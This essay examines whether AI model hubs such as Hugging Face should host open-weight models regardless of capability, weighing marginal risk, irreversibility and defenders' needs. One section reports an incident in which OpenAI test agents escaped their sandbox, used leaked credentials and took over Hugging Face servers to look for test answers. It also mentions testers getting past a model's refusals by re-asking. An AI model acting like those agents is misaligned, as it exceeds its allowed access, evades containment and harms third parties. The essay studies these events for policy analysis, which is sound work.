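# Neutral Hosting of Open-Weight AI Models and the Capability Levels at Which It Stops Being Defensible

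## What does it mean for a model hub to be neutral?

A model hub is a website that stores AI models and lets people download them. The best known is Hugging Face. Anyone with an account can upload a model there, usually without the company first assessing how capable it is. Neutral hosting means distributing any lawful model without judging how capable or dangerous it is. A neutral host may still ban particular content or stated purposes. The alternative is gatekeeping, in which a hub refuses, delays or restricts a model because of what the model can do.

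Many people accept neutral hosting as long as downloadable models add little to what a malicious person could already do, but many of them would reject it for a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Knowing what a hub hands over when someone downloads a model helps clarify the disagreement.

### Weights, and why publication is final

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little to improve the model's outputs, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Training a large model is expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing because the finished weights are just files. Anyone with those files, the code for applying the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The code usually comes with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq,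 Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the makers of a new design have to ship the code because every user would otherwise need to rebuild the design by hand.

A company that sells a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Because every request passes through the company's machines, the company can filter, log or refuse it, or close the customer's account. If staff discover that the model gives answers it shouldn't, they can change it for every customer the next day.

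Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. The developer does not see the requests, and its filters, monitoring and account bans do not apply to downloaded copies because they depend on its servers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is retained in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove it and share the resulting uncensored derivative.

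No one can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Deleting a model's page stops only new downloads from that page. The usual loading software keeps a downloaded model on the user's own disk, and Siddiq and colleagues note that later loads can run from this copy without contacting the network. Publishing a corrected version doesn't remove the old one either. A hub that wants to keep a model out of circulation therefore has to decide at upload or very soon after.

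### What a hub does besides storing files

A model hub stores models and provides search and ranking. On Hugging Face, each model sits in a repository, a folder that records every change to its files. The Hub documentation also describes "buckets" for large files that don't need this history. Search and ranking affect which models people find, even if the hub doesn't judge models by capability. Users can also "like" a model, and these counts matter enough that Hugging Face forbids people to trade rewards for them.

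Many of the models on a hub are derivatives, or modified copies of models that someone else released. One user shrinks a model to fit on a laptop, another retrains it for medical notes, and a third modifies it so that it no longer refuses requests. Each uploads the result as a new repository. A hub that refused to host an original model would therefore also have to decide whether to host its derivatives.

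Hubs can also set conditions for downloading a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose files users can access only after accepting conditions. This is a weak check if users only have to click a button, but it shows that hubs have options between hosting a model freely and refusing it.

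Hubs sometimes run models as well as distribute them. Hugging Face offers Spaces, small applications that run on its own machines, and its *Terms of Service* define an "Inference API" through which customers send requests to models on the hub without downloading them. Hugging Face can monitor those requests and cut off access, as the seller of a closed model can, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere. A hub could reasonably decline to run a model that it was still willing to distribute, or the reverse, and people arguing about "hosting" often conflate the two.

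When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that his company would buy Hugging Face, he said the hub had more than 18 million users, more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Siddiq and colleagues had counted about 2.1 million models in January 2026. If both counts are right, the hub grew by about 4,000 models a day over the eight months between them. The researchers judge manual review impractical at that scale.

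That is a good reason not to expect a person to examine every upload, but a hub may still be able to examine some. *Hugging Face*, a public guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, describes most of the hub's models as specialised for a single purpose, such as translating text or recognising images. The dispute over weapons and hacking concerns large general-purpose models and their derivatives, a much smaller group.

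### The sale to Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of that goes to Hugging Face's stockholders and up to $1 billion to retaining its employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated digest of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia is plainly paying for something other than current sales, since the price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, as Stanciuc (2026) calculated in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*.

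The deal has not closed. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and resumed it on 1 December. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the upheaval had not derailed the plan, and on 4 December the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators agreed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

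With the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and that developers will remain free to use whichever clouds and chips they like, with no obligation to use Nvidia's. He also expects Nvidia to help improve the platform's "safety" and "model evaluation", but doesn't say what either would involve. Nvidia's list of risks for investors includes the possibility that governments could restrict open models and so affect the platform, according to secwatch.observer.

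### Neutral towards whom, or towards what?

People who call Hugging Face neutral can mean quite different things by it, and Huang's promise is a good place to pull them apart.

He mostly promised neutrality towards suppliers, which means that a hub treats model builders, cloud companies and chipmakers alike, whoever owns it. The Justice Department's questions are about the same kind of neutrality. Stanciuc credits this neutrality with much of the platform's popularity, since the hub works with hardware that competes with Nvidia's.

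A hub that is neutral about content and purpose would host any lawful upload, regardless of what it depicts or what its maker says it is for. Hugging Face has never promised this and does not practise it.

The dispute over neutral hosting is about neutrality towards capability, which means that a hub does not consider a model's abilities when deciding whether to host it. The hub treats a model that can barely finish a sentence the same as one that can break into a bank's network, provided that neither breaks a rule on content or purpose.

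A hub can keep any one of these and drop the others. Hugging Face could honour all its commitments about clouds, chips and model builders and still refuse models above some level of ability, so long as it held every builder to the same level. In practice, doing both would be difficult. Huang says Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, with more than 500 there. If a hub owned by Nvidia refused a competitor's strongest model on safety grounds, both the competitor and a competition regulator would have an obvious reason to doubt those grounds. To make its refusals credible, the hub would need a published standard and probably an outside tester.

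### What Hugging Face already forbids

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, last captured the policy on 21 October 2026 and has recorded no changes since its first capture.

A long part of the policy covers content in the ordinary sense. The list in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* includes hate speech, harassment, sexual material made without consent, any sexual material involving minors, terrorist content, other people's private information and intellectual property infringement. According to the policy wording reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, clear violations of the policy or applicable law are subject to immediate action. Hugging Face can remove the material or suspend the account. Users can also report a repository,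 which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page.

Hugging Face's rule closest to cyberattacks bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", along with content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to the text in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Because the word "designed" makes the rule about purpose, it bans a repository advertised as a tool for breaking into networks but not one with the same weights advertised as a general assistant, though an attacker would get identical help from either. Stokel-Walker reports a removal in October 2026 that fits this pattern, and he points out that stripping a model's safeguards does not in itself show that somebody designed it for attacks.

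The malicious-code clause seems to cover what a file does, not everything a model could be used to do. Any good programming model can write malware if someone asks, so a rule about ability would require Hugging Face to delete most of the strong programming models it hosts, which it has not done. The verb "attempts" also fits a file that does something harmful better than a general tool that might.

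Another clause comes closer by requiring users, before they upload anything, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes this as a duty on Australian users. "Could be used" refers to capability, because it applies whatever the uploader intends. But the duty falls on the uploader, not the hub, covers only two kinds of output, and requires precautions without setting a level at which a model becomes unacceptable. It doesn't cover help with growing a pathogen or breaking into a power company unless the output also counts as pro-terror material.

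Hugging Face also keeps some discretion, stating that it "may also moderate other types of Content" as machine learning advances (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*). The company could cite this sentence to refuse a model for being too capable, without changing the wording. The sentence gives no test, capability level or procedure, so uploaders can't predict when Hugging Face would use it.

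None of these clauses makes a model's capabilities alone a ground for refusal. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent the central value of its rules, with attention to what users see and how uploads represent people's identities. In the company's undated *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff said they would consider where an upload came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. These are sensible concerns for a site whose troubles involve faked pictures of real people, but neither document lists what a model could let a stranger do in the future.

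GitHub, where programmers share code, has a similar rule. It bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" the use of AI tools to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Under its *synthetic media and ai tools* policy, staff look at a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. The rule is broader than Hugging Face's "designed to", since a project can suggest a use that its makers never state, but staff are still judging what the project is for. ModelScope, the hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, matters here mainly as an alternative source of models. Siddiq and colleagues count it among the major model-sharing platforms, and its users can fetch and load models in much the same way.

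### What a model adds

A rule about capability needs a way to describe how much a model contributes to harm, usually in terms of uplift, baseline and marginal risk.

Suppose a town library is deciding whether to lend a handbook on picking locks. Of 100 beginners with no help, 2 can open an ordinary front door within an hour. With the free videos already online, 30 can. With the handbook, 33 can, whether or not they also watch the videos. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a baseline of what they could use otherwise. The handbook's uplift is 31 percentage points for a beginner with no other help and 3 points for one who has the videos. The library should use the 3-point figure, because its readers have the videos.

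Marginal risk is the risk that the handbook adds over a stated baseline. A small uplift can create a large marginal risk when many people attempt the crime, or when a single success does enormous damage. If a thousand would-be burglars borrow the book and each tries one door, an uplift of three percentage points means about thirty extra burglaries. Marginal risk also changes with the baseline. If another publisher put the same handbook online, the library's copy would add almost no risk, even though its text was unchanged.

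The baseline for judging whether an AI model is dangerous is the internet, older open-weight models, and closed models with their safeguards in place. Two people can disagree about the danger after seeing the same test results because one compares the model with a search engine and the other with last year's best open-weight model.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer, a hub or a government changes how it handles a model. Hubs already have grounds to remove models that break the law or whose makers advertise an illegal use, and few people object to such removals. People disagree about the capability level at which a hub should refuse a lawful model with no stated harmful purpose, and some would set no threshold for such models.

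## Which arguments on each side depend on what the models can do?

A capability threshold makes sense only if the reasons for hosting a model weaken, or the reasons against it strengthen, as the model improves. But some common arguments about open-weight models have nothing to do with capability, and some arguments for neutrality get stronger as models improve.

### The case for neutral hosting

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on powerful models with widely available weights. Open-weight models could do far less then, but Hugging Face's response already contains most of the arguments that defenders of neutral hosting use today.

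One argument for open weights is that outside researchers need them. They often have to run a model on machines they control to measure how much of its training data it has memorised or how much electricity it uses. Researchers who send their tests to a company's server may not know which version of the model they are testing, because the company can replace it at any time. Hugging Face added that developers may underplay a model's faults, often unintentionally.

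The company also argued that open-weight models mostly added little risk. It compared their risks to those of ordinary software and expected hostile governments to build their own models. But it wrote that an open-weight model could be riskier than a closed one if misuse required retraining that the closed model's seller doesn't offer, if software could easily recognise malicious output, and if the closed model's safeguards withstood simple evasion. The argument for low marginal risk therefore rests partly on closed models having poor safeguards, so better safeguards would weaken the case for neutral hosting even if open-weight models didn't change.

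Hugging Face considered sexual images of real people made without their consent the most serious risk at the time. The models that worried it most fell well below the capability thresholds then under discussion, so a capability limit would have missed them. A group with moderate resources could train such a model from scratch.

The NTIA also asked whether hosting services should host models that fail safety standards, and who should set those standards. Hugging Face replied that "use and utility are contextual" and described its content rules, documentation requirements and the access controls it offers developers, but it did not answer either question directly. It also wrote that nobody had a standard for weighing risks against benefits or a clear method for deciding who should get access. These remarks support the argument, which the company did not quite make itself, that a private business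 with no agreed test and no public mandate shouldn't decide which lawful tools people may have.

It did claim that a platform can act after release by attaching warnings to a model, restricting access to it, or removing it, "drastically reducing availability". On this view, a hub can host a model first and deal with problems as they appear.

The arguments became more political in July 2026. Four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). None of the original signatories sold a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed frontier models, joined over the following weekend. Willison's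 *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recorded 235 signatories by 2 August.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models, prevent customers from being locked into one supplier and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that closed models can also fail, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They ask policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely but ask nothing of hubs, so a hub could agree with the whole letter and still refuse to host a particular model.

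In a post promoting the letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang argued that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and "enable sovereignty". He compared the dispute to early scepticism about open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change makes a narrower argument. She thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

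### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Shortly before the letter appeared, two closed models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which gave defenders of open weights their best recent example.

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that university researchers built to measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, running without its usual safeguards so that OpenAI could measure its full capabilities. Both ran as agents, planning and carrying out long series of steps by themselves. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet.

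The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents stuck on hard tasks began probing their surroundings, and many left notes for one another in a shared system that supplied software packages. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that system to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and found login credentials that its users had accidentally made public. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and later run the agents' commands.

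Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one of those programs to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered any public model. They then had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

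Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

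Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

Clément Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison considered the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts people trying to secure software.

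The episode does support Delangue on two points. A filter that protects the public most of the time can lock out a defender during an emergency, and a model on the defender's own hardware avoids that problem. The episode also weakens the argument that closed weights alone keep people safe, because two closed models broke into another company.

The episode Hugging Face describes is weaker evidence for neutral hosting. GLM-5.2 had to read attack logs, not invent attacks. A hub with a strict limit on hacking ability might still have refused the model, since the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). But Hugging Face's account doesn't suggest that the analysis needed that much offensive skill, and a hub with a higher limit would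 have kept the model available.

Approved access to a hosted model was a possible alternative to open weights. After the breach, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

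Gatekeepers can also point to the aftermath. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. Nobody could have done that if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. OpenAI also found that its commercial products' safeguards would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but anyone running downloaded weights can leave such safeguards out.

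The breach also reveals very little about criminals, because no person ordered the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The incident is good evidence of what a strong model can do to a real company, but no open-weight model took part in the attack.

### The case for gatekeeping

AISI sees benefits as well as risks in open-weight models. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, pay only for computing power and rely on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. AISI's researchers use open weights for some of their safety work.

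The risks come from the same openness, because a company that releases a model's weights permanently loses control over how people use them. The safeguards still in the weights did little to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI concludes that openly releasing models with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

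Irreversibility is a reason to wait even when a model is probably harmless. Suppose a hub's staff think there is a 1 in 20 chance that a new model would give attackers serious help, and two weeks of testing would settle the question. Suppose also that hosting the model for a year brings 100 units of benefit, so a two-week delay loses about 4, and that hosting a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm over the year.

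If the hub hosts the model at once, the expected result is 100 minus a twentieth of 1,000, which is 50. If it tests first and hosts only a safe model, the expected result is nineteen-twentieths of 96, or about 91. If the hub could recall every copy when the tests came back, a dangerous model would do only two weeks of harm, about 38 units, and hosting at once would be worth about 93, slightly more than testing first. Testing first is therefore better in this example only because the copies can't be recalled.

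The choice also depends on how likely danger is. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, hosting at once would beat waiting by 99 to 96. With these numbers, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance passes about 1 in 226. The argument about irreversibility therefore depends on capability. Releasing a weak translation model is also irreversible, but no one would need to recall its weights.

The example assumes that two weeks of testing gives a clear answer and that people who would misuse the model can't get it elsewhere in the meantime. Tests of dangerous abilities often give less clear results, and a hub that waits for certainty may wait indefinitely. Still, a two-week delay is realistic. In August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a paid service but held back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity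 Gains* (2026).

In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, disagrees with people who would wait for evidence of real harm before restricting anything. It argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, because the models already released were weaker than the ones people worry about. By the time harm is obvious, the responsible model may already be on many private machines. CFG also points out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. It wants developers to open models in tiers, as evidence of their safety accumulates.

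Hubs matter to gatekeepers because there are few points at which anyone can slow a model's spread. The developer decides whether to publish. A hub can then delay or restrict the first wave of downloads, but after those nobody has much control. Hugging Face's 2024 response supports this argument. The company wrote that removing a model from a platform can limit its spread, and that peer-to-peer sharing, in which users pass files directly to one another, offers no such control.

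Delay is valuable if defenders use the time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this argument in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun limiting its strongest cyber abilities to trusted defenders so that they could find and fix flaws first. Other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. Brockman expected the next one, GLM-5.3, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". AISI also describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

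Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the open letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He does not want a ban on open weights. He wants governments to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop companies from copying closed models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A hub could refuse models that failed such a test, though none of his three proposals goes that far.

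Nearly everyone quoted here has money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models that nobody can download. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's business model can help predict its position. OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern well, since it signed the letter in July and its president issued his warning in August. A self-serving argument can still be correct, so it makes more sense to ask when each argument holds.

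### Which arguments change with capability?

| Argument | Supports | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models add little to what misusers can already do | Neutrality | Weakens, unless people can already download an equally capable model |
| Public scrutiny makes open models safer | Neutrality | Weakens as an answer to misuse |
| A hub can act after trouble appears | Neutrality | Weakens, because the first misuse can do more damage |
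| Openness prevents a concentration of power | Neutrality | Strengthens |
| Defenders need models as good as the attackers' | Neutrality | Strengthens for cyber, much less for biology |
| Researchers need the weights | Neutrality | Strengthens, but restricted access can meet much of the need |
| Users get privacy, low cost and independence from a supplier | Neutrality | Does not depend on dangerous capability |
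| A private company lacks the authority and the standards to judge | Neutrality | Does not depend on capability |
| Nobody can recall or monitor downloaded copies | Gatekeeping | Strengthens |
| Users can remove the safeguards | Gatekeeping | Strengthens |
| Delay gives defenders time to prepare | Gatekeeping | Strengthens, as long as defenders have better models first |
| A hub is one of the few places to slow distribution | Gatekeeping | Depends on other sources of the model, not on capability |

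The argument from public scrutiny comes from open-source software. Thousands of people can read Linux's code, and when one of them finds a flaw, the maintainers fix it. Users install the fix because the flaw endangers them. Someone who downloads a model to write malware isn't endangered by its ability to do so, and has no reason to install a safer version. Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that scrutiny finds other problems. Hugging Face's 2024 response mentions attacks that work on both open and closed models, and researchers who study them on open weights help closed models too. That is a good reason to have open models, but it doesn't prevent misuse.

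One possible objection to the argument from irreversibility gets weaker as models become more capable. The objection is that a library can't recall a chemistry textbook either, and nobody thinks libraries should hold back chemistry textbooks until someone has tested them. The comparison works well for a model that mostly repeats what is in textbooks, but badly for one that can identify the mistake in a failed attempt and suggest what to try next, or carry out the task itself.

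People also point out that users get around the safeguards of closed models. In the blog post quoted by Axios, Nvidia writes that the risk of misuse is "not unique to open systems", which is true. In June 2026, after reports that users could bypass the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. It could do this because customers did not have the weights. Nobody has that control over downloaded copies, which matters more for more dangerous models.

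The Fable case also supports the other side, because a hospital or foreign government that relied on those models could have lost access through a decision in Washington. If AI models do a growing share of a country's work, whoever controls access to them gains more power, so Seger's argument, like the argument from irreversibility, gets stronger as models become more capable. Lawyers at the London firm Mishcon de Reya find Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warn that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

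Gatekeepers can answer that a limit on the most dangerous models would leave almost everything on a hub untouched. That is a good answer today for someone who needs a translator or a medical transcriber, but a weaker one if the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it valuable, as they do in programming. Governments can limit concentration in other ways, such as competition law or the public computing resources that the open letter asks for, whereas no one can recall a released model. This favours waiting when the danger is severe. But concentrated power can also be hard to undo, and a high capability score does not by itself show which risk is worse.

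The objection to a private company's authority over hosting applies equally to weak and strong models. Its critics can reply that Hugging Face already makes such judgements. It restricted GPT-4chan, a model whose training led it to produce a disproportionate amount of harassing text, and it told the NTIA that its past decisions drew on a model's design, data and documentation as well as test results. Hosting a model is also a decision, even if the hub makes it by default. The objection has force against a hub that invents its own secret limit, but a public standard and an independent tester would answer most of it. It therefore bears mainly on how a hub should make these judgements, and is only a weak reason for a hub never to make them.

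Research access doesn't require neutral hosting either. In 2024, Hugging Face itself described a "gated" model, which an independent organisation could release only to people with a well-motivated research project. Gating has drawbacks, because someone has to judge the applications, researchers without a well-known employer may struggle to qualify, and a single recipient could leak the files. Even so, a hub that gated its most dangerous models would still give researchers much of what they need.

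### Do defenders need open models more as attackers improve?

Delangue argues that attackers already use AI agents that ignore every rule, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open-weight models are the fastest way to spread them beyond the largest companies. If he is right, a hub should be more willing to host a model as cyberattacks get better, the opposite of what a capability threshold would require.

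In cybersecurity, it is hard to dispute that better defensive models become more valuable as attackers improve. A security team will fall behind agents that can try thousands of attacks over a weekend if people have to read every log by hand.

But defenders who need capable models don't necessarily need open-weight ones. They could use closed models through a programme like OpenAI's, without attackers receiving the same model on the same day. Whether that is enough depends on how well the programme works. A large bank will probably get in, but a small hospital in a country with few ties to the United States may not, and no defender wants to apply for access during an attack. Even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, gained access only after the breach.

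Hardware is a barrier to using open-weight models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Hugging Face could run a model of that size on its own machines, but many small organisations would have to rent computers or pay another company to run it, and that company might apply its own filters. Open weights still give these organisations a wider choice of suppliers, but not quite the independence that Delangue describes.

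Publishing a model also helps attackers, so the net effect depends on who makes better use of it. Defenders can examine their own source code, test their systems without hiding and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But they are slow, because a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and an attacker may need just one that hasn't. If defenders have had a comparable closed model for several months, they may have repaired many of the flaws that a new open-weight model could find. If the open-weight model arrives first, or defenders couldn't use the closed one, both sides start at the same time and the side that needs less preparation benefits. For cyber, the growing need of defenders therefore supports hosting after a short delay better than it supports immediate hosting or permanent refusal. The case for delay weakens as companies refuse more defenders access to their closed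 models.

The argument mostly fails in biology. Amodei worries that capable models may be able to help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Models may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to millions, so a population can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Amodei presents this as a concern to test, not an established fact. If he is right, a hub could reasonably host a model very good at finding software flaws, perhaps after a delay, and refuse one equally good at helping people grow viruses.

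## How much harm does hosting add that would not happen anyway?

When a hub refuses a model, some of the people who would have misused it will use a different model or download the same files from another site. The refusal prevents only the harm that people can no longer do by these other means. To estimate that harm, a hub needs two comparisons. The first is between a world in which anyone can download the model and one in which nobody published it. The second is between this hub hosting the model and refusing it, while other sites make their own decisions. Most research on marginal risk deals with the first comparison, because researchers wrote it for developers.

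### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) devised a six-step method for the first comparison. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They argued that without such a method, researchers can reach completely different conclusions from the same facts. An open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet.

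They worked through two kinds of misuse as examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Altering photographs into sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. How large is the risk without open-weight models? | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
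| 3. What defences exist already? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own scanning | Platforms remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. What do open-weight models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and real victims exist |
| 5. How easily could new defences cope? | Fairly easily, since defenders can use AI too | With difficulty, though platforms can act against specialised models and the images themselves |
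| 6. What is uncertain or assumed? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released stay usable, however safe later ones are |

The 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk of open-weight models as low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual sexual images, which fits what Hugging Face told the NTIA the same year. It also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. According to the paper, those six studies can't establish by themselves that open-weight models made things worse, but their gaps don't show that the models are safe.

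The low-risk verdict on software flaws was reasonable in early 2024, but applying it to 2026 would require repeating the analysis. The verdict relied on the absence of known attacks and on the explicit assumption, now the main point in dispute, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

Kapoor and colleagues listed some limits of their method. It can't reveal risks that nobody has thought of. It also gives no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, so it can't settle whether to release one. A hub has to add ways to do both to reach a decision.

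### How the baseline changes the verdict

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

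On this test, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing to what people could already get from the two downloadable Chinese models. It added nearly all the help that a closed model with working safeguards would have blocked. Compared with having no AI, it offered a beginner answers close to an expert's. A test score is not a measure of uplift, so these comparisons don't show how large the danger is.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers don't consistently state which they use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes release decisions that depend on "a moving target" and a company's internal rules.

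Competitors' models are a particularly convenient baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. It could let a company relax its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more people. They also doubt that companies can make the comparison accurately, since companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and safeguards.

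A hub's baseline depends on the question its staff are asking. To predict what refusing to host a model would change, they have to count the models people can already download, even if those releases were regrettable, but to judge whether the overall danger has become intolerable, they need a fixed baseline.

### A formula for hubs

Let H be the harm that a model adds each year if it is freely available:

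H = number of would-be attackers × rise in each one's chance of success × loss per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds its estimates from nearly the same quantities, but counts attempts instead of people. For each type of attack, it subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with AI, then adds up the differences. AI can increase the number of attempts, the chance of success, the damage, or all three.

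People can easily overestimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, because an attack usually has several stages and all of them must work. Suppose an attack has four stages and the attacker has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all four is about 6%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises to about 11%. But if one of the other stages has only a 1% chance, because it needs rare skill or equipment, the same help raises the total from about 0.13% to 0.23%. Help with one stage can therefore add very little risk while another stage remains a bottleneck, and much more once something removes that bottleneck.

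H also has to be an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by comparing deaths from heart attacks and sharks. Heart attacks kill vastly more people, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean many more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

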